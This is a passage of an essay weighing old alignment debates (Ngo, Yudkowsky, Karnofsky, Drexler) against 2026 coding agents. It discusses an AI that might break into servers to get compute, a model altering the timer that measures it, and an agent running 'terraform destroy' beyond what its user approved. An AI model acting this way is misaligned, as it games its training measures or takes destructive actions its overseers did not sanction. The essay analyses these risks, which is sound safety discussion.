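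Jeremy Gillen at first takes this to mean a goal combined with forbidden methods. He thinks such a system could exist and stay stable, but that training in the prohibitions would be as hard as training in the right goal. mattmacdermott means a less tidy system, one that has learned many useful habits from people and combines them well, but stealing computing power is not one of those habits.

Gillen objects that researchers constantly notice that something is missing, find a way to get it, and continue. An AI that learned this pattern in thousands of situations would probably apply it to a shortage of computers too. He claims that any truly new six-month project contains more than ten steps that are further from the AI's training than breaking into a server. mattmacdermott says he has no refutation, but he doubts that an intuitive sense of "different" is a good measure of how far training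 generalises. This is a serious gap in Gillen's argument, but experiments could narrow it by testing whether agents keep to the methods they were trained to use when they meet new obstacles.

Eric Drexler has proposed organising advanced AI as many separate services. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources, and none would need a broad goal. Much software already works this way. A deployment pipeline, for example, builds, tests and installs code in separate steps, each limited to its own task. Such limits reduce what any one service can do by itself, but they don't guarantee that the services behave well together. At AWS, separate programs for writing and applying DNS plans together removed every address for DynamoDB.

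### From a sorting function to a trading program

Ordinary programs differ greatly in how much their author has to predict:

| Program | What a good author has to predict | What a reader can check in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | How the code rearranges a list | Almost everything that matters |
| Deletion script | Which files exist and who still needs them | The rule, but not the files |
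| Trading program | How prices and other traders will react | The rules for placing orders, but not the profit |

Ngo's distinction works well for the sorting function. A model could become better than any person at writing fast sorting routines without learning anything about people. The function will have effects when a payroll program uses it, but nobody chose it for those effects. But the trainers have to measure speed, and if a model can alter the timer, even sorting offers it an outcome to influence.

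The distinction hardly applies to the trading program. Its value depends on what happens after it runs, so an AI that gets better at writing such programs is getting better at predicting a market full of people and other programs, even if it only writes text and never places an order. A reader could approve every line and still have little idea whether the program would make money or what it would do on a day like 6 May 2010.

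A backtest is an example of Ngo's hypothetical planning. A trading firm selects a program for its results on recorded market data, which can't react to the program's trades, and then runs it in a live market that can. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that a planner for imaginary situations becomes dangerous when someone applies its output to the real world. It also shows a limit on such a planner's power, because the program will often do worse in the live market.

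### What coding agents changed

By 2026, the arrangement in Veedrac's story was a standard product. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop. Marc Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, adapted the definition from the programmer Simon Willison. In a coding agent, the model proposes a command, a tool runs it, and the output becomes part of the model's next input, which provides the sensor that the paperclip script lacked.

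On this definition, whether a model is a tool or an agent depends on how someone has connected it. Alexey Grigorev used Claude both ways, as a tool when it advised him to keep his websites separate and as an agent when it ran `terraform destroy`. In Terraform, Yudkowsky's one line of difference is a single command option, `-auto-approve`.

Grigorev's loss supports both sides of the 2012 argument. With the permission checks off, he was using software that acted without requiring approval, as Yudkowsky had said most software does. But Grigorev had agreed only to a proposal to clean up duplicates, and Karnofsky's tool would probably have prevented the deletion by first showing him a report of the predicted outcome.

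Shah's argument that people can stop a bad plan if they understand it therefore depends on what they read and how much time they have. As AI tools increase the amount of code, reviewers are pressed to read less of it and spend less time on each change. If companies also have AI systems review the code, people may approve changes based largely on another model's summary. Yudkowsky's 2012 question then applies to the summary, because something has to select what goes into it.

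Some of the evidence from 2021 is also out of date. Ngo cited GPT-3 as a system that could reason but soon lost track of what it was doing. Coding agents now work through long series of edits and commands, so developers have made models that began by predicting text much more persistent. Yudkowsky doubted that the most dangerous systems would look like GPT-3, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply by turning up a setting. Language models now have such a setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted programs' outputs far more accurately when Chen and colleagues turned it up.
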